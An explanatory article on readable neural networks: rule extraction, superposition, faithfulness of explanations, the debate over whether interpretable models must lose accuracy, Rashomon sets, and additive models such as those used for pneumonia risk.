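# Readable high-performance neural networks: accuracy, transparency and validation

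## What makes a neural network opaque, and what would make it readable?

An artificial neural network is a computer model that turns inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question, into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. Developers choose a training procedure that adjusts the numbers in the model until its outputs fit a set of examples, but they do not choose what the trained model computes. These networks are the most accurate tools available for many hard problems in vision and language. Most of them are also black boxes, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow the steps in between.

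Research on readable high-performance networks aims to build a network that matches the best available performance and whose internal mechanisms an operator (the person who uses, supervises or answers for the network's decisions) can read, check and correct. "Reading" is easiest to understand in a network small enough to read completely.

### A network of six numbers

Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 1996), gives such a network. It has five inputs, x1 to x5, each either true (1) or false (0), and a single output unit. Each input connects to the output unit, with weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 respectively. The output unit also has a bias of −9, which is its starting total. The network multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results to the bias, and returns 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise.

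Suppose x1 and x2 are true and the rest are false. The total is 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, so the output is 1. Making x3 true can only raise the total, and x4 has a weight of 0, so neither can change the output. Making x5 true does change it, because the total drops to −3. Craven derives three rules that describe the network exactly. The output is 1 when x1, x2 and x3 are true, when x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false, or when x1 and x3 are true and x5 is false. Equivalently, the output is 1 exactly when x1 is true and at least two of the conditions "x2 true", "x3 true" and "x5 false" hold.

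Larger networks connect many such units in layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer holds the answer, and hidden layers lie between them. Each unit passes its result, or activation, to units in the next layer. A network without hidden layers can only separate its inputs with a straight boundary, and most real problems need a more complicated one.

Training adjusts a network's weights and biases to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the outputs move away from the right answers. If the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−total), replaces the hard threshold in Craven's network, any total becomes an output between 0 and 1. With x1 and x2 true and a correct answer of 1, the total of 1 gives an output of 0.73. A common loss for this case is the negative logarithm of the output, here 0.31. Calculus gives the direction in which to change each weight and the bias. One step of size 1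 raises the weights of x1 and x2 and the bias by 0.27 each, and leaves the other weights alone because their inputs were 0. The total is now 1.81, the output 0.86 and the loss 0.15. In a network with hidden layers, the backpropagation algorithm works backwards through the layers to calculate the correction for every weight. Training repeats these steps over many examples. The loss usually includes no term for whether a person could understand the resulting weights.

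### Why the trained weights do not read like a program

Neural networks are hard to read partly because of their size. Craven was writing about networks with hundreds or thousands of parameters, and language models now have billions. A very long program can still be readable if each line does something a person can name, but weights mostly don't. Even in the six-number network, a weight means little on its own, because doubling all five weights and the bias leaves every output unchanged. Craven notes that once there are hidden layers, the effect of one input depends on the values of the others and may even change direction. Hidden units are also hard to label because they often form distributed representations, in which a meaningful feature of the problem corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns.

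A more specific account of this sharing is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. (A feature here is an internal pattern that stands for a concept, such as the colour red.) *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a minimal example in which two neurons represent three colours. One solution is to treat the two activations as coordinates on a plane and give the colours directions 120 degrees apart: red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). Multiplying each activation by a colour's matching coordinate and adding the results measures how much of that colour is present. If only red is present, the measurement is 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the others. A ReLU, a common type of unit, sets negative numbers to zero, which makes the answer exactly right. But if red and green occur together, each comes out at 0.5 instead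 of 1, a kind of error researchers call interference.

A network can benefit from storing more features than it has dimensions when those features rarely occur together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training small networks on artificial data, starting with five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When each feature was rare, the networks did store more features than they had dimensions, but the features interfered with one another.

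This makes the units confusing to read one by one. In the colour example, the second neuron is positive for green, negative for blue and does not respond to red, so the network has no "red neuron" or "green neuron". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron in a language model that may respond to city names, date formats and fragments of program code. Such neurons are called polysemantic. Superposition would explain them, but it remains a hypothesis for large models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such neurons appeared even though the network had enough units for every feature.

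The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is in one respect easier to take apart than older networks. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Every layer contains attention heads, which mainly bring in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms the information at each position. Both add their results to the stream:

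new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the stream therefore equals the starting numbers plus the sum of everything the components have written to it, and researchers can measure each component's contribution separately. Each contribution is a long list of unlabelled numbers. Researchers can't expect the individual numbers to mean anything, because no operation in the stream singles out one coordinate from the rest, so a feature can lie along any direction. Inside the MLP, the ReLU or a similar function acts on each neuron separately, so neurons there are more likely to have individual meanings, but they are still often polysemantic.

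### What people mean by transparency

Discussions of transparency often conflate at least three different things. One is disclosure, which means that a developer publishes a model's code and weights. Outsiders can then run, test and modify the model, and researchers need this access to study its activations. Disclosure is nearly enough for understanding Craven's network, because a patient reader can work out the rules from the six numbers, but it is only a first step for a model with billions of weights.

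Following the computation requires much more. One must know what the parts do and how they combine to produce outputs for inputs in general. Test results are not enough to establish this, because two models may give identical outputs on every test case but compute them in different ways, one of which fails when conditions change.

Someone who has just received a diagnosis or a refusal usually wants only to understand that one decision. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018), a survey, draws on psychological research to show that such questions contain a comparison, even when nobody states it. If a classifier labels a picture an indigo bunting, pointing to the colour blue is a good answer for a person who expected a different bird. A person who wonders why the label was not "denim trousers" needs to hear about wings and a beak instead. A satisfying explanation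 of one decision can therefore be short, and it may leave the reader with no idea how the model will treat the next case.

### Built-in and after-the-fact explanations

One of the two broad ways to make a network's workings available to people is to make it interpretable by design, which means structuring and training it so that the parts a person reads are the same parts that produce the output. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by requiring the readable components to lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing designs by what people read: contributions of individual inputs, explicit functions, named concepts, comparisons with stored examples, or logical rules. Some designs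 keep their accuracy by letting extra information bypass the readable parts. Gao and colleagues still count these as interpretable by design, but concede that the explanation then only partly matches the computation.

A post-hoc explanation describes a finished model using tools that played no part in its training. Examples are heat maps that mark the influential pixels in an image, and the probes and sparse autoencoders that researchers use to search a trained network for concepts. This approach appeals to developers because they can train whatever model performs best and explain it later. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, has disputed that developers need to give up accuracy to get a readable model.

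An explanation made afterwards may be wrong about the model. Its faithfulness is how well it predicts what happens when someone changes the model or its input. Suppose that the inputs to Craven's network are findings about a patient, that x4 stands for chest pain, and that an output of 1 is a warning of heart disease. The network returns a warning for a patient with findings x1, x2 and x4. An explanation that cites the chest pain is medically sound and would convince most doctors, but it is unfaithful because x4 has a weight of 0. The warning stays when the chest pain is deleted from the record and disappears when either x1 or x2 is deleted.

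People are poor at noticing this kind of error unaided. Weld cites experimental findings that people think a claim more likely to be true merely because they are given an explanation for it, and that they prefer single-clause explanations even when a longer one is more probable. Researchers have not always guarded against the error either. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers studying network internals often show that their explanations are understandable but give less attention to whether they are faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations. They also cite a 2018 result by Adebayo and colleagues that some methods for highlighting influential inputs are insensitive to the model's parameters, which means the resulting heat maps cannot describe what those parameters do.

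### Rule extraction in the 1990s

Before deep learning, researchers already wanted to combine a network's accuracy with something people can check. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation. They reviewed methods for turning a trained network into if-then rules and proposed criteria for judging those methods. *Understanding the data*, an overview page that refers readers to this survey, lists accuracy, fidelity to the network, comprehensibility and consistency as criteria for good rules. Preserving performance was an explicit aim, and Setiono and Liu (1995), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, reported that their rules kept the high predictive accuracy of the original networks.

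*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, gives the clearest figures on how much accuracy is lost when a readable model replaces a network. Their algorithm, Trepan, runs the network on as many cases as it needs, including invented ones, and builds a decision tree that imitates the outputs. On heart-disease data from 303 patients, the network classified 84.5% of test cases correctly and the extracted tree 81.8%, compared with 71.0% for a tree that a standard algorithm learned directly from the data. Across four datasets, the extracted trees were 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points less accurate than the networks. The loss in accuracy was small, but so were the networks, which had at most 40 hidden units. On the heart data, the tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of test cases, a measure Craven and Shavlik call fidelity. In the other 5.9%, the tree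 cannot explain the network's decision because it reaches a different one. Even where the two agree, fidelity is a weaker property than faithfulness, because a tree can match the network's outputs without computing them in the same way.

Even a small network can be hard to describe with a short list of rules. With n yes-or-no inputs, there are 3^n possible rules of the simple "if A and not B" type, since each input can appear as true, appear as false or be absent. Fifty inputs give about 7 × 10^23 candidates. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun avoided an exhaustive search by starting from single cases and widening them into rules that he could prove correct. He applied the method to a network with only five hidden units that distinguished safe positions of a robot arm from those in which it would hit its table. Eleven rules covered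 more than half of the possible positions, but 10,000 rules covered only 84.4%. Thrun doubted that compact and accurate rule sets would ever exist for arbitrary networks, and wrote that "neural networks are their own best description". Much later work has looked for readable units inside the network instead of rules to replace it.

### How to measure readability

Craven and Shavlik found comprehensibility difficult to measure, so they counted the parts of their trees instead. The number of terms is still the simplest measure, but it depends on what counts as a term. On the heart data, Trepan's trees had fewer decision points than the standard ones (11.8 against 17.5 on average) but more symbols (20.8 against 17.5), because each decision point combined several conditions. A count also doesn't measure whether readers know what the terms mean, and ten terms with obscure definitions may be harder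 to use than a hundred familiar ones.

For networks that researchers take apart after training, the corresponding measure is the size of a circuit, the small set of units and connections that carries out one behaviour. A small circuit is easier to read, but it may be wrong or incomplete. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether the behaviour fails when researchers ablate the circuit (overwrite its activations with neutral values) and whether it survives when they ablate everything else. The first test can be misleading when a network has more than one way to produce the same output. In Craven's network, let x1, x2 and x3 be true and x5 false, which gives a total of 5. Removing either x2 or x3 lowers the total to 1 and leaves the output at 1, so neither input seems to matter when tested alone. Removing both lowers the total to −3 and changes the output.

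A more direct test is whether a person can predict the output. Weld regards this as too strict and prefers "what if" questions, in which a person predicts how the output will change when one feature changes. For example, a model may judge the tone of a text by adding up weights for thousands of words. Nobody can do the whole sum in their head, but anyone can look up the weight of a single word and tell what deleting it would do. Barez and colleagues propose scoring an explanation by how much better people who have seen it predict the output than people who have not. The comparison is necessary because people can often guess a good model's output from their own knowledge of the task. Such studies are expensive, and the results depend on who takes part, since an explanation that is clear to a specialist in network internals may be opaque to a doctor. An explanation can also score well just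 by imitating the network's outputs. A person who had mastered the Trepan tree for the heart data could predict about 94% of the network's outputs on similar patients and would still know nothing about its hidden units.

The remaining yardstick is the share of the output that named parts account for. Researchers rebuild a layer's activations from the parts they can name, run the rest of the network on the rebuilt version, and calculate how much of the performance survives:

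share recovered = (loss with the layer ablated − loss with the rebuilt layer) / (loss with the layer ablated − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the rebuilt layer is 2.4, and ablating the layer raises the loss to 6.0. The share recovered is 3.6/4.0, or 90%. If a gentler form of ablation raises the loss only to 3.0, the same rebuilt layer scores 0.6/1.0, or 60%. Papers that use different baselines are therefore hard to compare. The score also does not test whether the names are correct, and because it is an average, it does not show which cases remain unexplained. In Thrun's robot arm, the rules became progressively narrower towards the boundary between safe and unsafe positions, so the space that 10,000 rules failed to cover lay mostly where a mistake would drive the arm into the table.

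## Must a readable model be less accurate?

The belief that a readable model must be less accurate is older than deep learning. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) gave a well-known statement of it based on two methods he had helped develop. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that lead to an answer. Breiman had once shown a tree about delays in criminal trials to a group of Colorado judges, and overheard one tell another that he had known a certain district was slow. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees, perhaps a hundred, that vote on the answer. The trees differ because they are built with some randomness.

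Nobody can follow a vote among a hundred trees in this way. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. The forest made fewer errors than the single tree on all ten datasets in his comparison. Its error rate was 3.4% against 12.4% at recognizing letters of the alphabet, but 24.2% against 25.3% on diabetes data. He called the conflict between accuracy and interpretability the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler explanations are better, and advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand the model.

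DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, charted the same idea when inviting proposals for its explainable AI programme in 2016. The chart ranks types of model and shows accuracy falling as explainability rises. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) points out that the chart is not based on data and has no scale on either axis. It is therefore evidence only of what its makers believed. Breiman's error rates do provide evidence of a trade-off, but they come from one way of growing trees.

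### What a larger class of models guarantees

There is also a mathematical case for a trade-off. Take a large class of models, such as all decision trees with up to 100 end points, and a readable class inside it, such as the trees with up to seven. Every model in the small class also belongs to the large one, so on any given set of cases:

lowest error in the large class ≤ lowest error in the small class

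Restricting the class of models can never improve the best possible fit, but it may worsen it only slightly or not at all. This compares the best model in the full class with the best in the restricted one, and a developer with a limited number of examples cannot identify either for certain. The developer can find the model that fits the training examples best, but in a large class that model may fit well because of accidents in the data.

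Suppose that 70% of patients with a certain medical history relapse, and that nothing in their records distinguishes those who will. Predicting a relapse for all of them is right 70% of the time, and no model can do better on new patients. A very flexible model could use irrelevant details to tell the training patients apart, memorise their outcomes, and be right about all of them. If it then predicts for each new patient the outcome of the most similar training patient, it is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), which is 12 points worse than the simple rule.

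Careful developers guard against this by testing candidate models on cases kept out of training, so a large class of models need not do worse than a small one. How much better the larger class does on new data depends on the problem and can't be derived from the inequality.

### Rudin's reply

Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model is necessarily less accurate. Her main claim is that deep networks and random forests often do no better than short rule lists or simple weighted sums on tabular data, where each column is a quantity people recognise, such as age or income.

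One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that takes more than 130 factors as input and that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. An algorithm learned a short rule list from Florida data that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. The list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and false alarms. Because experts designed COMPAS by hand, the comparison does not show that the list matches the best neural network.

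Credit data from the company FICO allow that comparison. In 2018 FICO and several universities ran a competition using these data. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, report an accuracy of 72.2% for an eight-layer neural network, 72.3% for boosted trees (trees trained in sequence to correct earlier errors) and 73.8% for a readable model that adds up scores in two stages. The margins of error are about two points, so the three models are effectively tied. A single decision tree with seven end points reached about 72%.

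Breiman saw a larger gap partly because of how he grew his trees. His algorithm, CART, dates from 1984 and chooses one question at a time without reconsidering earlier choices. Newer algorithms search for the model that minimises a total such as:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth having only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point. Balancing error against the number of rules in this way is computationally hard, and Rudin (2025) accepts in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman could hardly have done it on the computers of the time. She also recalls that Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair, Isaac (now FICO), replied to Breiman's 2001 paper with a counterexample. Hoadley's readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman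 dismissed this as an exception.

Rudin goes further and argues that readability can raise accuracy. Her team used records dating back to the nineteenth century to try to predict which manholes in New York would catch fire or explode. Different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on a fixed version of the data. The larger gains came after power engineers read the simple models and spotted mistakes in the data and the assumptions. This is a good argument for readable models during development, but the gains came from better data, so a black box retrained on the corrected records might have improved as well.

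### Why many good models make a simple one likely

Rudin's explanation of why simple models do so well starts from another of Breiman's observations. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30 for an equation, and Breiman noted that many of the resulting equations usually have errors within 1% of the lowest. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events.

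Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, turned this into a theory. The Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose error on the training data is within a chosen tolerance θ of the lowest:

error of the model ≤ lowest error in the class + θ

The tolerance is typically a loss of 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy, according to *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025). The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in the class that belong to the set. If a class contains a million models and 5,300 of them are in the set, the ratio is 0.53%.

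Now suppose 1,000 of the million models are simple and are scattered through the class at random. Each has a 0.53% chance of being good, so the probability that at least one is good is 1 − 0.9947^1000, or about 99.5%. With only 100 simple models, the probability drops to 41%.

Simple models are not a random sample, so Semenova and colleagues also prove a result without that assumption. It mainly requires that small changes in a model's outputs cause only small changes in its loss, and that every good complex model has a simple one within some short distance δ, measured by how far their outputs differ. Each ball of radius δ that fits inside the Rashomon set then contains at least one simple model. The set therefore contains at least as many simple models as the number of non-overlapping balls that fit inside it, and a larger set can fit more balls.

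The argument depends mostly on the second condition. This condition is plausible for tabular data, because shallow trees can approximate many deeper ones, but for other problems, assuming it comes close to assuming the conclusion. The size of the set alone guarantees very little. When the same researchers estimated the ratio on 38 datasets, using trees seven questions deep, even the "large" values were around 10^−37 per cent. With a ratio that small, the random-scatter calculation would require more than 10^39 simple models.

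The practical evidence is a correlation. Semenova and colleagues found that on the datasets with the largest ratios, five standard algorithms of very different complexity performed within about 5 percentage points of one another. They therefore suggest running several algorithms and, if all do about equally well, treating a search for a simple model as probably worthwhile. This test can mislead, since some datasets with tiny ratios also gave similar results across algorithms. A difference of 5 points is also not negligible, since it is more than Craven and Shavlik lost on any of their four datasets when they replaced a network with a tree.

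In an earlier version of this work, *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (2019), Semenova, Rudin and Parr fitted increasingly complex models to 52 datasets. In every case, the training error of the best model fell and then levelled off, while the share of good models shrank. This suggests that very simple models lose accuracy, but that extra complexity gains almost nothing beyond a certain point. A readable model should therefore lose little accuracy if people can still follow it at that level of complexity.

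### How noise favours simpler models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes noise as a reason why accuracy levels off early on many tabular problems. An outcome is noisy if cases with identical inputs can turn out differently. For example, whether someone is arrested within two years depends partly on events after the prediction is made, such as finding a job. The paper argues in four steps that this noise leads to simpler models.

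1. **Noise makes measured error less certain.** Take a model that is wrong in 10% of cases, and suppose that chance flips 20% of the outcomes. Its error rises to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26%. The variance of its loss, which is the error times one minus the error, rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

2. **Training results become a worse guide to new cases.** For models that are close to the best, the researchers prove that, with high probability, the error on new cases exceeds the training error by at most

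   2C/(3n) + √(2σ²C/n)

Here n is the number of training cases, σ² is the largest variance among the near-best models, and C grows with the logarithm of the number of these models. If C is 10 and n is 1,000, the increase in variance from step 1 raises this limit from about 5 percentage points to about 7.

3. **The developer chooses a simpler class.** Complex models now do visibly worse on held-out cases than in training. The researchers simulated this choice on four real datasets, and the best depth for a tree fell as they added noise.

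4. **Good models make up a larger share of the simpler class.** Allowing deeper trees adds many more bad models than good ones. Across 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio was higher for simpler trees and simpler linear models. By the earlier argument, an even simpler model may then do about as well.

Steps 1 and 2 have general proofs. The proof of step 4 covers only certain trees and makes assumptions about the data. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of the support for the link between noise and large Rashomon sets comes from experiments. Noise is not the only cause, since the 2022 study found large ratios on some datasets with little noise.

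Breiman's error rates mostly fit this account. The forest was only slightly more accurate than the tree on the diabetes data, where it was still wrong about a quarter of the time, but much more accurate on letters, which have a definite right answer. The glass data are an exception, since the forest had an error of 22.0% and the tree 30.4%.

The argument is weaker when the dataset is large or when more informative inputs are available. With 100,000 cases instead of 1,000, the limit in step 2 falls to about 0.6 percentage points even with the noise, so a large enough dataset can support a complicated model. Noise also depends on which inputs the model receives. An outcome that looks random given a patient's age and blood pressure may be much more predictable from a scan. A simple model can therefore be as accurate as any other model given the age and blood pressure, but less accurate than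 a network that uses the scan.

### Images and language

Rudin does not extend the noise argument to most work on images and language. She writes that a picture of a chair always shows a chair, and that "unimaginably complex neural network models" dominate such fields. Rudin and colleagues add that the Rashomon set can be extremely small when a complicated function produces the labels without any noise. For the same reason, they expect a real trade-off when a simpler model is used to imitate a finished one. Thrun's robot arm also involves labels without noise, since the arm either hits the table in a given position or doesn't, and 10,000 rules could not cover every position.

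Accurate classification does not always require a complex model. Rudin and colleagues note that almost any method can recognise the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection, because the classes lie far apart. The classes in harder image sets are not so well separated. Using only five columns of a table may make a model easy to read, but using only five pixels of an image makes it useless, because a pixel has no meaning on its own. A simple image model has to use larger features, such as a wing or a beak, which the network must first learn to detect. Rudin reports that networks which compare parts of an image with stored examples come close to the accuracy of the black boxes they were built from. The comparison is readable, but it relies on earlier layers that remain hard to read.

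Medical images can combine noisy outcomes with meaningless raw inputs. In an April 2026 keynote, Rudin argued again that the supposed trade-off is often wrong, and described her team's work on a black box that predicted breast cancer years ahead from mammograms. According to INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), the team found that the model relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts. A much simpler model that they built around this asymmetry performed "nearly as well". This result is weaker than the tie on the credit data, but it gave radiologists a warning sign they could check, which the team had needed the black box to find.

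Language is even harder to explain with this theory. Rudin counts it among the problems without noise, but that description fits questions with one right answer better than next-word prediction, because most sentences can continue in several ways. Yet very large networks are the best at predicting the next word, possibly because so much text is available and the penalty for noise shrinks quickly as examples accumulate.

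A more basic obstacle is the condition that every good model has a simple one close to it. Many different networks may predict text equally well, but nobody has identified a class of small, readable models that comes close to them. In AIhub's August 2026 interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin said that researchers have "no idea how to make large language models interpretable" because they do not know what interpretability means for them. She accepts black boxes where errors matter little or where a person can correct the output, as when software outlines organs on a scan.

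A developer can still use the Rashomon effect without looking for a small model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to constrain training so that it produces a network with readable parts from among the many that would perform equally well. The mathematics does not guarantee that such a network exists, so only experiments can show how much, if at all, the constraint reduces accuracy.

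### Equally accurate models with conflicting explanations

Having many good models also creates a problem for explanation. To measure how much four models of the credit data relied on three variables, Rudin and colleagues scrambled one variable at a time and recorded how much the loss increased.

| Model | Accuracy | Outside risk score | Recent credit inquiries | Share of credit limit in use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
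| Boosted trees | 72.3% | +18% | +1% | +3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | +15% | +1% | +12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | +2% | +2% | +23% |
| Two-stage additive model | 73.8% | +1% | +8% | 0% |

The share of the credit limit in use is by far the most important of the three variables in the logistic regression, but scrambling it makes no difference to the additive model. Anyone who examined only one of these models could draw the wrong conclusion about what predicts default.

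Explanations of a single case can conflict too. Suppose that two lenders score applicants on income and savings, each measured relative to the average, and refuse anyone who scores below zero:

lender A: score = 2 × income − savings
lender B: score = 2 × savings − income

If income and savings are equal for nearly all past applicants, the two formulas give nearly all of them the same score and are about equally accurate. An applicant with −1 for both income and savings scores −1 with either lender, and both refuse the loan. The low savings added one point to lender A's score but took two off lender B's. The formulas also lead to conflicting advice, since raising savings to the average would make lender B's score positive but lower lender A's to −2.

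This happens with real models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites a 2022 study by Brunet and colleagues in which models of nearly identical accuracy gave the same feature opposite signs, with no way to predict when. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) treats such disagreements as a reason to question whether explanations are faithful. In the loan example, though, each explanation is perfectly faithful to its own formula, and the two conflict because the data do not determine which formula to use.

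Both lenders' formulas are as readable as a model can be, so readability does not remove this arbitrariness, but it does let people see which formula is in use and object to it. A loan officer would probably reject both, because both penalise applicants for having more money. Rudin's group therefore wants algorithms to return the whole Rashomon set, so that experts can choose a model that makes sense to them and check which variables matter in all the good ones. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, report that existing methods need immense amounts of memory and time even for small decision trees, and offer a much faster approximation for such trees that regularly recovers almost the whole set. Developers of large neural networks have no such set to choose from, and usually have to explain whichever network their training run happened to produce.

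## How do additive networks work, and how well do they do on tabular data?

The readable model that came out slightly ahead on FICO's credit data is an additive model. It scores facts about an applicant separately and then adds up the scores. Statisticians introduced models of this kind in the 1980s, and newer versions use neural networks or boosted trees to learn the scores. The general form is

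F(x) = f0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fK(xK)

The features x1 to xK are the columns of the table, f0 is a constant, and each other f is a curve that turns the value of one feature into a score. The total in Craven's six-number network already has this form, with a straight line for every curve. Curves that bend can represent more, such as the danger of a body temperature that is too low or too high.

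A person can read the whole model by looking at K graphs. The graphs describe the model exactly, because its output is the sum of one score from each graph.

### One prediction by hand

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used an additive model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. About one in ten did, so the constant is about −2.2, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 10%. The curve for age adds roughly 0.35 at 86 and subtracts roughly 0.27 below 50. The curve for temperature adds roughly 1 or more above 41.5°C, and the curve for diastolic blood pressure (the lower of the two usual readings) adds as much as roughly 1 between 20 and 50.

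Suppose that an 86-year-old has a temperature of 41.6°C and a diastolic pressure of 30, that each of these readings adds exactly 1, and that the patient's other features add nothing:

F = −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 + 1 = 0.15

probability = 1/(1 + e^−0.15) = 54%

A 45-year-old with the same readings has a total of −0.47 and a probability of 38%, so the difference in age changes the probability by about 15 percentage points. If temperature and blood pressure added nothing, the same two ages would give 14% and 8%, a difference of 6 percentage points. A feature's score never depends on the other features, but its effect on the probability does. Each extra point in the total always multiplies the odds by 2.7.

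Sometimes the score itself should depend on another feature. In the pneumonia data, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest. One curve for age cannot both rise and fall, so Caruana and colleagues add terms for pairs of features:

F(x) = f0 + sum of fi(xi) + sum of fij(xi, xj)

A reader can view each pair term as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the score. The 46 features in the pneumonia data form 1,035 pairs, which is too many to inspect. The algorithm therefore fits the single-feature curves first, then ranks the pairs by how well they account for the remaining errors. It kept 10 pairs, giving the model 56 terms in total.

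### Two ways to learn the curves

A neural additive model has one small network for each feature, which takes the feature's value and returns a score. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) used networks with three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units. The model adds the scores and a constant, and backpropagation trains all the networks together. If the total for a patient aged 70 with a fever was too low, training slightly raises the age network's score at 70 and the temperature network's score at the patient's temperature. After training, the developer runs each network over the range of its feature and plots the results. Because each network has only one input and one output, its graph shows everything it does over that range, and nobody has to read the weights.

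Relationships in real data sometimes jump, and ordinary networks tend to smooth over the jumps. Agarwal and colleagues showed this with artificial data in which the correct output varied at random across 100 neighbouring points. A network of 1,024 ReLU units learned a fairly smooth curve and missed most of the changes. They therefore designed a unit that multiplies its input by e^w instead of w. Raising w from 3 to 4 increases the slope from about 20 to about 55, so small changes to w during training can produce a sharp step. Such units also fit noise easily, so the developer has to restrain them, for instance by switching off random units during training.

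An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, fits the same form with trees. All the curves start flat. The algorithm fits a shallow tree on one feature to the model's remaining errors, adds a small part of the result to that feature's curve, and moves to the next feature, cycling through all the features many times. The finished model can contain millions of trees, but unlike Breiman's forests it stays readable, because every tree uses only one feature (or one pair) and all the trees for age add up to a single curve with many small steps. The algorithm also repeats the procedure on resampled data, and the spread between the repeats shows where a curve is uncertain, usually because few cases lie there.

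Agarwal and colleagues found the two methods about equally accurate on four datasets. Their additive model did about as well as an unrestricted neural network at predicting deaths in intensive care (0.830 against 0.832, where 1 is perfect) and at detecting credit card fraud. It was clearly worse at predicting California house prices, with a typical error of 0.562 against 0.492, plausibly because it handles location poorly. The model learned that prices jump at the longitude of San Francisco, but it has to add the same amount for every house at that longitude, whatever its latitude.

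### Asthma and pneumonia

The pneumonia data come from a large project in the mid-1990s that aimed to identify low-risk patients whom hospitals could treat as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5.

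The project also tried a method that learns if-then rules, and one of the rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Using this rule to decide whom to admit would send people with asthma home, even though their lower death rate came from intensive care.

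The researchers inferred that neural networks trained on such data must also have learned the asthma rule, though nobody had read it in the networks themselves. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma column, but decided not to use the networks on patients because they could not find out what else needed correcting. Caruana and colleagues suggest that pregnant women, for example, might also have received intensive treatment and so look safe to send home. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern as a single negative weight that anyone could see and change.

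Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets of 14,199 patients, training on 9,847 and testing on the other 4,352. They also predicted which patients of a large hospital would return within 30 days, training on almost 200,000 patients with 3,956 features each.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
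| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairs was the best of the five on pneumonia and tied with boosted trees on readmission. This comparison did not include the old neural networks, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, close to the additive model's lead of 0.014. A later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, describes the additive model as equal to the best of those networks. The networks' large advantage of 0.09 was on a different dataset, and nobody knows whether an additive model would have matched it there.

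The graph for asthma showed that it misleadingly lowered the predicted risk. Other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, probably for similar reasons, and no one on the original project had noticed either effect. The graph for heart rate had a gap because someone had entered every normal heart rate as 0, so 91% of patients had a rate of 0 and none had a rate between 40 and 120.

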